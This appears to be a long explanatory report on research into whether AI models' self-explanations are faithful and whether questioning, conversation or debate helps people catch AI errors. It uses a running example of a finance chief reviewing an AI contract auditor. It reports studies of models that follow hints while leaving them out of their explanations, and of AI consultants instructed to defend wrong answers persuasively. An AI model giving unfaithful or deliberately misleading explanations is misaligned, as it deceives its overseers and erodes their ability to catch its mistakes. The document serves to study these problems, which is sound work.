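Eftekharizadeh argues that when a model follows the expert but leaves the expert out of its explanation, the transcript cannot establish that the model had no access to the real cause when it wrote the explanation. Two different processes can produce exactly the same words. The model may write the explanation without using the expert's sentence and make up a story that fits the answer, or the sentence may influence the explanation without appearing in it.

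The finance chief is misinformed in both cases. The difference matters more to a developer trying to fix the auditor, because a model whose explanations already draw on the real cause may only need training to state it.

Researchers can look inside a model to check whether its explanation matches how it reached its answer, but internal evidence can also mislead. Eftekharizadeh searched for a direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that varied with the option an expert had named. In one model, the direction predicted the named option almost perfectly. Changing the activity along this direction also shifted the words the model was about to write in its explanation more than changing it along a random direction did.

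Most of this apparent evidence that the explanation used the expert's sentence came from the fitting procedure. When Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the options the expert had named, that direction produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. A fourth model passed one such check, but the real and control interventions had changed its activity by different amounts, which weakens the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments did not establish whether the models had access to the cause of their answers.

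For some simple tasks, researchers can trace enough of the computation to compare it with the model's explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

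People explain addition that way, and a model can learn the explanation from their writing, but it has to develop its own way of doing the sum. Anthropic wrote in its summary of this research that there are limits to what anyone can learn just by talking to a model, and compared this to how people don't know how their own brains work.

The schoolbook method does give 95, so someone who checked the explanation step by step would find no mistake. Similarly, the finance chief confirmed every reason for the warehouse verdict but drew the wrong conclusion about the other contracts.

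*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models' explanations match their internal activity on questions with a hidden intermediate step. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, for instance, a model would normally first have to identify Ingmar Bergman. The researchers checked whether the intermediate name in the explanation also appeared in the model's internal activity. For Gemma-2-27B, an older open model, it did in 69 per cent of cases where the final answer was right and in 60 per cent where it was wrong.

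### Reports that follow a label

An executive may also ask an AI system about its own condition, for example whether it had difficulty with a task. Szeider tested such reports by changing a tool's description but not the situation. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new objection. At each step they rated their strain from 1 to 7.

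In some runs the models could use a tool described as resetting their "processing state" and relieving strain. The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the experiment's 200 runs succeeded. But after using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description, which only reported that the system was working, produced much smaller drops. Szeider then kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, and the full effect remained. In two of the four models, the effect also persisted when the models were told to ignore such language and report only on progress.

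Szeider does not claim to know whether the ratings were false or accurately reported an internal state that the description had altered. In either case, the ratings did not track the task. They were about strain, not the reasons for a verdict, so the result is only indirectly relevant to the warehouse answer. It is more relevant if the finance chief asks the auditor how thoroughly it worked, because the auditor's answer might depend on whether the software labels a step "text extraction" or "full compliance verification".

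### Predicting other answers from an explanation

The finance chief wants to know what the auditor probably did with the other 399 contracts, which doesn't require a complete account of its internal activity. The evidence on this question is more favourable. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

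Researchers gave 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short descriptions of real or realistic cases, each with a question that had two possible answers. One description is of a male patient in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and the model has to say whether he has heart disease. In other cases, it has to say whether an employee will soon leave or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gives an answer and explains it.

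The researchers then picked a similar case from the same dataset, differing in one or two features. Five other language models predicted how the first model would answer it, once after seeing only its original answer and once after also seeing its explanation. The experiment covered 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

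(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 75 per cent of the time without the explanations and 80 per cent with them, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 per cent. A score of zero means that the explanations did not help, and a negative score means that they made the predictions less accurate.

All 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. Accuracy itself rose by only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, because the predictors were already right most of the time. Very small models gave less helpful explanations, but among the commercial models, size and score had no clear relationship.

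A sensible explanation might help the predictors no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from another family. In every family, the models' own explanations helped slightly more. The largest gap was for the GPT-5 models, which scored 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with substitutes.

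Mayne and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model that had seen only the question and the answer supplied roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of what the finance chief learns from her auditor's answer may therefore be reasons any capable system would suggest for passing that contract. These can help her make predictions, but she could get most of them without asking the auditor.

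Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one example from a set of moral dilemmas, a vehicle will kill four men if it goes straight or four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. In another version, the men and women switched places. By that principle the model should have gone straight again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

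The moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex or race had almost no effect, so the explanations were not mainly concealing prejudice. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant factors.

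Part of the shortfall arises because the models sometimes answer the same question differently, so nobody can predict them perfectly. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8 per cent. The actual score was 35.6 per cent, so inconsistency leaves much of the gap unexplained.

These findings are compatible with the poor results on hints. An explanation can correctly describe how a model usually weighs a patient's age and symptoms, yet omit the expert's remark that decided one answer. The finance chief might learn from the warehouse answer that the auditor generally looks for price caps, but not whether the email from procurement had overridden that check.

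Mayne and colleagues measured averages, and they caution that these may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. An audit is similar, because most of the harm from a bad report comes from the few contracts it gets badly wrong. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. The observers were language models, so the gains may differ for a human reader.

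### Whether the tests measure faithfulness at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations. The tests rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, including that a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly. But a language model may change its answer because someone removed a comma. So if the verdict on the warehouse changes when a researcher deletes the supplier's name, the name may have influenced the verdict, or the model may have reacted to the edit itself.

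Another assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately, so a researcher can measure its contribution by removing it. But language models can use general knowledge to make up for the missing part. Some still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Bhan and colleagues raise a related problem with inserting words. A new word may lead the model to rely on a different part of the text, and an explanation that names that part might then be correct even though the test counts it as unfaithful.

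These objections are strong against conclusions drawn from a single changed answer, but weaker against Eftekharizadeh's result. The models moved to the option the expert had named, whereas random sensitivity to wording would have scattered their answers. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by comparing cases from existing datasets, and they estimated the effect of inconsistent answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction-based measures, which they regard as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their criticism doesn't address the best evidence in favour of self-explanations.

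Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, whatever it reveals about the model. On this view, the finance chief would treat the claim about standard liability limits as a reason to read the liability clauses. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible only if she checks the contracts themselves, and she can't check all 400.

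### Whether models can learn to explain themselves

Training can make explanations more faithful only if models have some access to what drives their answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) tests for this access by training one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's answers, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information beyond that record. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

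Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That is far too unreliable for an audit interview, but it counts against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the processes behind their output.

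In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this access. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether and how removing the hint would change the answer.

Before training, the model got this exactly right 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. After training, it was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model trained to explain the same answers, reached 58.1 per cent, so knowledge of the records alone does not account for the whole improvement. Li and colleagues still recommend always checking such self-descriptions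 with more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings.

Li and colleagues kept the model being explained fixed while they trained its copy. A company would want an AI auditor to explain the auditor's own current behaviour, which training can change. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier answers. They also penalised it for moving away from those answers, but its behaviour still shifted somewhat.

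Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for questions with hints, 82 per cent for judgements of people's personal conflicts, and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. The model had thus learned to describe its new behaviour, although all the explanations it was trained on described its old behaviour.

The effect depended on how Guo and colleagues trained the model. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. In another experiment, they varied the share of training explanations that agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent agreed, but not at 60 per cent. They trained and tested each model on a single kind of task, so it is unclear whether broader training would work as well.

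In both studies, researchers named the hint or other cue and asked what would happen without it. The finance chief's question, "Why did this contract pass?", does not identify an influence for the auditor to consider. Cheah and colleagues found that models can learn to recognise an influence but still not mention it in an open explanation. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with yes-or-no labels to identify whether an inserted word had changed their answers. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still tended to be generic and sometimes denied that the word had any effect.

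The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned an inserted word if it had changed the answer and left it out if it had not. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Their paper also reports scores above 0.6 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but it prints identical figures for both training methods, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

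Some of this improvement may not come from better disclosure. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the models changed, so the models' decisions may have shifted to match the labels. The explanations also became shorter, which reduced false mentions but could remove context that a reviewer needs.

The training carried over to new sets of questions much better than to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama3.1-8B scored only 0.18 when the influence was a teacher's opinion, and Qwen3-8B showed even less transfer. An auditor that learned to disclose the effect of an approved-supplier list might still fail to mention the email from procurement.

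## Experiments in which people question an AI system

A faithful answer helps the finance chief only if it makes her better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers can test this by giving people decisions with known right answers, letting them question an AI system about its advice, and counting how often they accept its wrong advice and reject its correct advice.

### Ten loan decisions

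*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment on explainable AI (XAI) in which 306 people each judged ten loan applicants. Participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income, credit history and loan size, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a prediction from an AI model that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their decision.

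Everyone received predictions from the same model, but the explanations differed between five groups. One group got none. Another could open a dashboard with five types of explanation, including a ranking of the facts that had most influenced the prediction and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse it. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, choosing their questions from a menu. In one of these groups, the script also directed participants back to the three facts behind their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to an agent running on GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and put the results into fluent prose.

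These tools analysed the loan model's behaviour, an advantage that the finance chief does not have when her auditor explains itself.

Relative self-reliance is measured over cases where a person's first judgment was right and the AI's was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept their judgment. For example, a participant might rightly judge an applicant creditworthy, see the model predict the opposite, and have to choose whether to change their answer. The finance chief would face a similar choice if she read the warehouse contract herself, felt uneasy about the liability exclusion, and then heard the auditor call it standard for the trade.

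The matching measure for good advice is relative AI reliance. Of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, it is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

| Explanation | Relative self-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Accuracy of final decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 minutes |
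| Scripted conversation | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted conversation about the person's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Free conversation with the GPT-4 agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four groups with explanations gave up correct decisions significantly more often than the group without explanations. The people who could ask the agent anything kept their correct decisions in only about one case in nine, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. They also took nearly three times as long as the group without explanations.

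Explanations also made people more willing to accept correct advice, although that increase was statistically significant only for the basic scripted conversation. The gains roughly offset the losses, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An executive who looked only at accuracy would miss that the explanations had changed which mistakes people made. In an audit, dropping a justified worry about the warehouse could leave the company without compensation after a fire, which would be much worse than wasting a lawyer's afternoon by reopening a sound contract.

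Low self-reliance can be a sensible policy. Someone who copied the model every time would have had a relative self-reliance of zero and scored 70 per cent, more than any group averaged. But a company that asks a person to review an AI system's verdicts wants that person to catch the system's errors, and a reviewer who keeps their own answer only one time in nine catches very few.

The agent group also did worst on a test of how well people understood the model. Participants named the three facts that had most influenced their decision, and the researchers compared these with the facts that had most influenced the model's prediction. This measure is indirect, since someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. However, the agent group's final decisions matched the model's predictions 89 per cent of the time, so its members often accepted a prediction while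 basing their decision on different facts from those the model used.

People in the agent group did not report significantly more trust in the model than the group without explanations did. The other three groups with explanations rated the model as easier to understand and predict than the group without them did, and the agent group's ratings fell in between. If the researchers had only asked people how much they trusted the model, they would have missed that the agent group deferred to it most.

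He and colleagues suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance and that fluent conversation strengthened the illusion. The experiment did not isolate this cause, because the agent differed from the scripted chatbot in the questions it allowed, the quality of its prose and the time it took. Participants in the second half of an hour-long session may also have accepted the AI's advice because they were tired.

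The participants were lay people recruited online, and more than three-quarters had no background in machine learning. The model was wrong about three times in ten, so each participant had at most a few chances to resist one of its mistakes. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which kept them from picking whichever test gave the best result. But they added the GPT-4 agent as a follow-up outside that plan, so the figure of 0.11 needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

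The abstract also claims more than the results support. It says the conversational interface can help people understand the system better than the dashboard does, but the test of that hypothesis found no significant difference, and the body of the paper acknowledges that the hypothesis was not supported.

### Earlier and later tests of conversation

An earlier system, TalkToModel, gave more encouraging results. Slack and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to let people ask questions about a machine-learning model in ordinary language. According to He and colleagues, most participants in that study preferred TalkToModel and performed better with it.

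*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites TalkToModel among the early evidence that conversation helps people answer questions about a model faster. But people can get faster at finding out what a model did without getting better at noticing when it is wrong, so the paper's own experiment tested whether conversation helps people find a model's errors.

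The researchers trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, season and time of day, and deliberately gave it too little data. It learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Some could also ask questions of an assistant running on an OpenAI language model, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

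Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without help and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| Measure | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
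| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, because the differences were so small. But 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers call these results preliminary and note that participants made only modest use of the assistance.

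Both groups in the bicycle experiment beat the model, while people in the loan experiment did worse than the model they were reviewing. One likely reason is that the bicycle participants knew from the start that their model was flawed and saw the right answer after every practice case. All of them got this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. If feedback was the main cause, the finance chief would gain more from practising on twenty old contracts whose faults are now known than from an hour of conversation with the auditor.

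### Questioning an expert who may be defending a wrong answer

The participants could see the loan applicants' details throughout, but the finance chief can't read 400 contracts, so she depends on the auditor for both the evidence and the verdict. Consultancy experiments put people in a position like hers. A judge questions one expert, the consultant, whom the researchers have told to defend a particular answer, whether or not it is right.

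*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method using difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question with two possible answers but could not read the story. The consultant had the full text, could quote short passages that software marked as genuine, and was equally likely to be defending the right answer or the wrong one. The judge asked questions for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, then gave a probability for each answer.

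When the consultants were people, mostly members of a university debating team, judges chose the right answer 74 per cent of the time. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges in 40 per cent of sessions. In 52 per cent of the mistaken judgements, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

The judge had to ask for a passage without knowing it existed, as with the missing definition of "consequential loss" in the warehouse contract.

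The judges' scores show how much their misplaced confidence cost them. Michael and colleagues scored each session as

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says "50 per cent" at the start and stops scores exactly −1. Suppose another judge always continues three times, always claims to be 90 per cent sure, and is right 74 per cent of the time. The average score is then

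0.74 × log₂(0.9) + 0.26 × log₂(0.1) − 0.15 ≈ −1.13

This judge picks the right answer much more often than chance but scores worse than one who admits to knowing nothing, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The actual average for sessions with human consultants was −1.24. In an audit, the equivalent mistake is telling the board that the contracts are safe when a few hours of questioning justify only slight confidence that they are.

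With GPT-4 as the consultant instead, judges were right 80 per cent of the time. They did better when it defended a wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended a right one (74 per cent), apparently because its lies were easy to detect. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is a poor guide to how persuasive current models are.

These experiments can supply measured values for some of the invented numbers in the finance chief's Bayes' rule calculation. Judges accepted GPT-4's answer in 74 per cent of sessions when it was right and 13 per cent when it was wrong. A judge's acceptance was therefore good evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. If half of the human consultants defended the right answer, judges accepted right answers from them about 88 per cent of the time and wrong ones 40 per cent, a ratio of only 2.2. Acceptance was therefore weaker evidence with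 the human consultants, who were more skilful.

This ratio is more useful to an executive than the judges' overall accuracy because it does not depend on how often the consultant is wrong. Consultants in these experiments defend a wrong answer half the time, and a working auditor is presumably wrong far less often. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for systems that learn from human ratings. An auditor that has made an ordinary mistake, however, has not been told to defend it, and might retrieve the schedule and correct itself when the finance chief asks about the definition.

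### Adding an opponent

Debate gives the judge a second expert who argues for the opposite answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A weaker questioner could in theory check a stronger answerer in other ways, but debate is the method researchers have tested most directly against consultancy with human judges.

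In the science-fiction experiment, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent of the time after consultancy. The debates also took fewer rounds. An opponent who has read the story can quote a passage that the first expert left out, so the judge does not have to guess what to ask for. When GPT-4 argued both sides, judges were right 78 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the 80 per cent when it acted as a consultant.

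A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear advantage for AI debaters. The experiment used similar stories and questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a language model picked the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate, 78 per cent when they questioned a single AI consultant, and 60 per cent without any expert.

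Khan and colleagues also tested whether letting judges ask questions helped. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could comment and question either side after each round. The two groups were equally accurate. The researchers found this surprising, because judges can use questions to direct a debate towards whatever they are least sure about. In consultancy, the most common cause of error was again that judges failed to get the key quotations from a consultant with the wrong answer.

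In tests with language models as judges, choosing more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debate, where two AIs argue for opposing answers, but less accurate in consultancy, where one AI argues unopposed. A developer that tunes an auditor until users find its answers convincing may therefore make interviews with it less informative, unless something argues against it.

Judges also did worse when the experts could only argue, without verified quotations, and did best when they saw the quotations without any arguments. Even honest-sounding commentary helped the side with the wrong answer. So the finance chief might learn more by asking the auditor for the exact wording of every clause that limits the warehouse's liability than by asking why it considers those limits acceptable.

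### When judges start with an opinion

Executives often have views about a supplier before they open the report, whereas nobody has prior beliefs about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about it, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o.

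Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 56 per cent among people with mainstream views, but rose from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent among sceptics.

In 140 of the study's sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer faced a consultant defending the wrong one, and the judge kept the right answer in 49 per cent of them. This figure is equivalent to relative self-reliance, except that it pools the sessions instead of averaging over people. The consultants were instructed to win the argument, yet people resisted them more often than the loan participants resisted a mistaken prediction that GPT-4 merely explained. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but people evidently often give up a correct judgement even when the AI system isn't trying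 to mislead them.

The judges responded to the truth to some extent. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75 per cent of sessions in which the consultant had the right one. Over all the consultancy sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If the finance chief is 90 per cent confident in the report and an interview of this quality persuades her, her confidence should rise to about 92 per cent.

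The newest experiment uses a much stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Of the 507 participants, 80 questioned a single consultant and 92 read a debate about the question they had to answer.

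| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning one consultant | 51% | 49% | 57% | 73% |
| Reading a debate | 41% | 58% | 58% | 68% |

People who questioned the consultant became much more confident but no more accurate. About 23 per cent of them switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and 20 per cent switched from wrong to right. Their final accuracy was near 50 per cent. If the consultant was right about half the time, as the design intended, they accepted its wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so such an interview should not change the finance chief's mind.

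After a debate, 21 per cent moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 4 per cent moved from right to wrong. The second figure also bears on under-reliance, because an executive might fear that a system assigned to attack every verdict would scare her out of accepting sound ones.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started with an accuracy of 41 per cent, below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The final gap of nine points is small enough to arise by chance in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements without having experts in each field verify them. The evidence that confidence rose after consultancy is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same people before and after, and the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

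### What the experiments have in common

| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

With AI consultants, accuracy fell from 80 per cent in 2023 to 49 per cent in 2026. Each generation of models may have become better at misleading its questioners, as the tests of persuasive consultants suggest, but the tasks also changed. Judges of the science-fiction questions saw quotations that software had checked against the story. Claude Opus 4.5 argued without a shared source text, so its judges had much less to check its claims against. If an auditor cites clauses and the finance chief looks them up,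 her position is closer to that of the judges in the earlier experiments.

Debate did better than consultancy in four of the five comparisons, usually by about ten points. The finance chief could try debate by instructing a second system to argue that the warehouse contract should have failed. If that system opens the schedule at the back of the contract, it can show her the definition of consequential loss without her having to think of the question.

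Every question in the experiments had two possible answers, one of which was right. The executive's problem is less clear-cut, because "no serious problem in 400 contracts" has no single opposite for an opponent to defend. She would have to break it into narrower claims, such as "the warehouse must pay if it destroys our goods", and there are far too many for her to judge a debate on each.

An executive might hand the judging to another AI system to save time, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results with this approach. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent after it questioned a consultant, with a similar but statistically uncertain drop after debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates. These models could often answer correctly beforehand, so persuasive arguments had more opportunity to mislead them than to inform them. A company would need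 to test its own combination of models before relying on it.

### Whether people ask at all

Participants in most of these experiments had little choice about hearing explanations or arguments. In the loan experiment, people with a conversational interface could not move on until they had seen at least two types of explanation. When Kruschel and colleagues made the assistance optional, people made little use of it, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus larger than their base pay.

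Judges can also stop too soon. In the debates between people about science-fiction stories, a quarter of the wrong judgements came from judges who decided after one round, before either side could answer the other. The finance chief similarly asked one question about one contract, then moved on to the other 399.

Some people may prefer not to hear an AI's reasons. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants making decisions about real loans avoided explanations when their bonus depended on repayment. A finance chief whose bonus depends on renewing supplier contracts before the end of the quarter might also avoid questioning the auditor, because an answer could expose the gap in the warehouse contract and force her to deal with it. The board could not then assume that she asked no questions because she found the report convincing.

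## Experiments in which people read an AI system's explanation

Many AI systems give reasons for their findings without being asked. The finance chief's report could have included a sentence or two of explanation beside each of its 400 verdicts, and she would have read some of them before she thought to ask anything. Researchers can isolate the effect of these explanations by giving some people an AI system's advice alone and others the same advice with a written explanation.

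### Screening proposals with and without reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, describe a field experiment in one of the yearly competitions that the entrepreneurship platform MIT Solve runs for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, either on its own or with a written rationale.

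Evaluators with AI advice were more likely to decide as GPT-4 recommended (by 19 percentage points, according to the working-paper version), especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI advice chose better than people working alone, as measured against experts' in-depth assessments of the proposals. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the advice more often than the recommendation alone did, but it didn't improve their choices.

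Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version of the paper as finding that recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales, by this account, removed the benefit of the advice, whereas the 2025 version had found that they added nothing.

The loss came from people failing to override GPT-4 when they should have. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those who also read a rationale. These are spoken figures, and they may rest on only a handful of cases, because GPT-4 can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48 proposals.

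Lane and colleagues say that rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. Evaluators followed GPT-4 more readily when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and it is easy to give consistent reasons against an unconventional proposal. A contract auditor might likewise fail a warehouse agreement that charges by the pallet moved instead of by the month, and give three persuasive, consistent reasons. If the finance chief dropped a good supplier because of those reasons, she would be over-relying on the auditor.

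The company may not mind some of these errors. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the revised paper by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that rationales led evaluators to let through fewer weak proposals but reject more good ones. It adds that the researchers think explanations could suit compliance screening and fraud detection, where a company may prefer cautious decisions.

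*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that rationales raised agreement by 12 percentage points when GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement. They made no difference when it failed a proposal on objective criteria or recommended passing one. This held for both experts and non-experts. The warehouse verdict was a pass, so the experiment offers no direct evidence that a written reason would make the finance chief more likely to accept it. But "standard for the trade" is a subjective judgement, the kind on which rationales raised agreement when GPT-4 failed a proposal.

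### The same pattern before and after language models

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021, when explanations were still mostly highlighted words and charts, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, cites several experiments in which people given wrong advice made worse final decisions than they would have made alone, even when the advice came with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to the mental shortcuts that people use for most decisions. Someone who relies on a shortcut does not work through an explanation, so its flaws have little effect on their decision.

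Explanations from language models have produced similar results in medicine. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and doctors judged pictures of skin lesions. When the AI system was right, explanations improved the lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the answer alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with an explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the answer alone. They also often became more confident in the wrong answer. The doctors were better at resisting wrong explanations.

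*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses. The AI system was right in 73 per cent of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in those cases and lowered it when the system was wrong.

An average over all decisions can therefore make explanations look helpful just because the system is usually right. The finance chief's auditor is presumably right about most contracts too. She needs her own judgement for the few it gets wrong, and these explanations did harm when the system was wrong.

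### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Some researchers reply that the explanations in many of these experiments gave people no practical way to check the advice. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos, who studies over-reliance, describes people working with an AI system that summarised a passage and explained its summary. Working through the summary and explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so she was not surprised that people accepted the system's answer without doing either.

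One view is that people decide whether to check an AI system's advice by weighing the effort against the expected benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check against it. Fok and Weld reviewed the wider literature and argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice.

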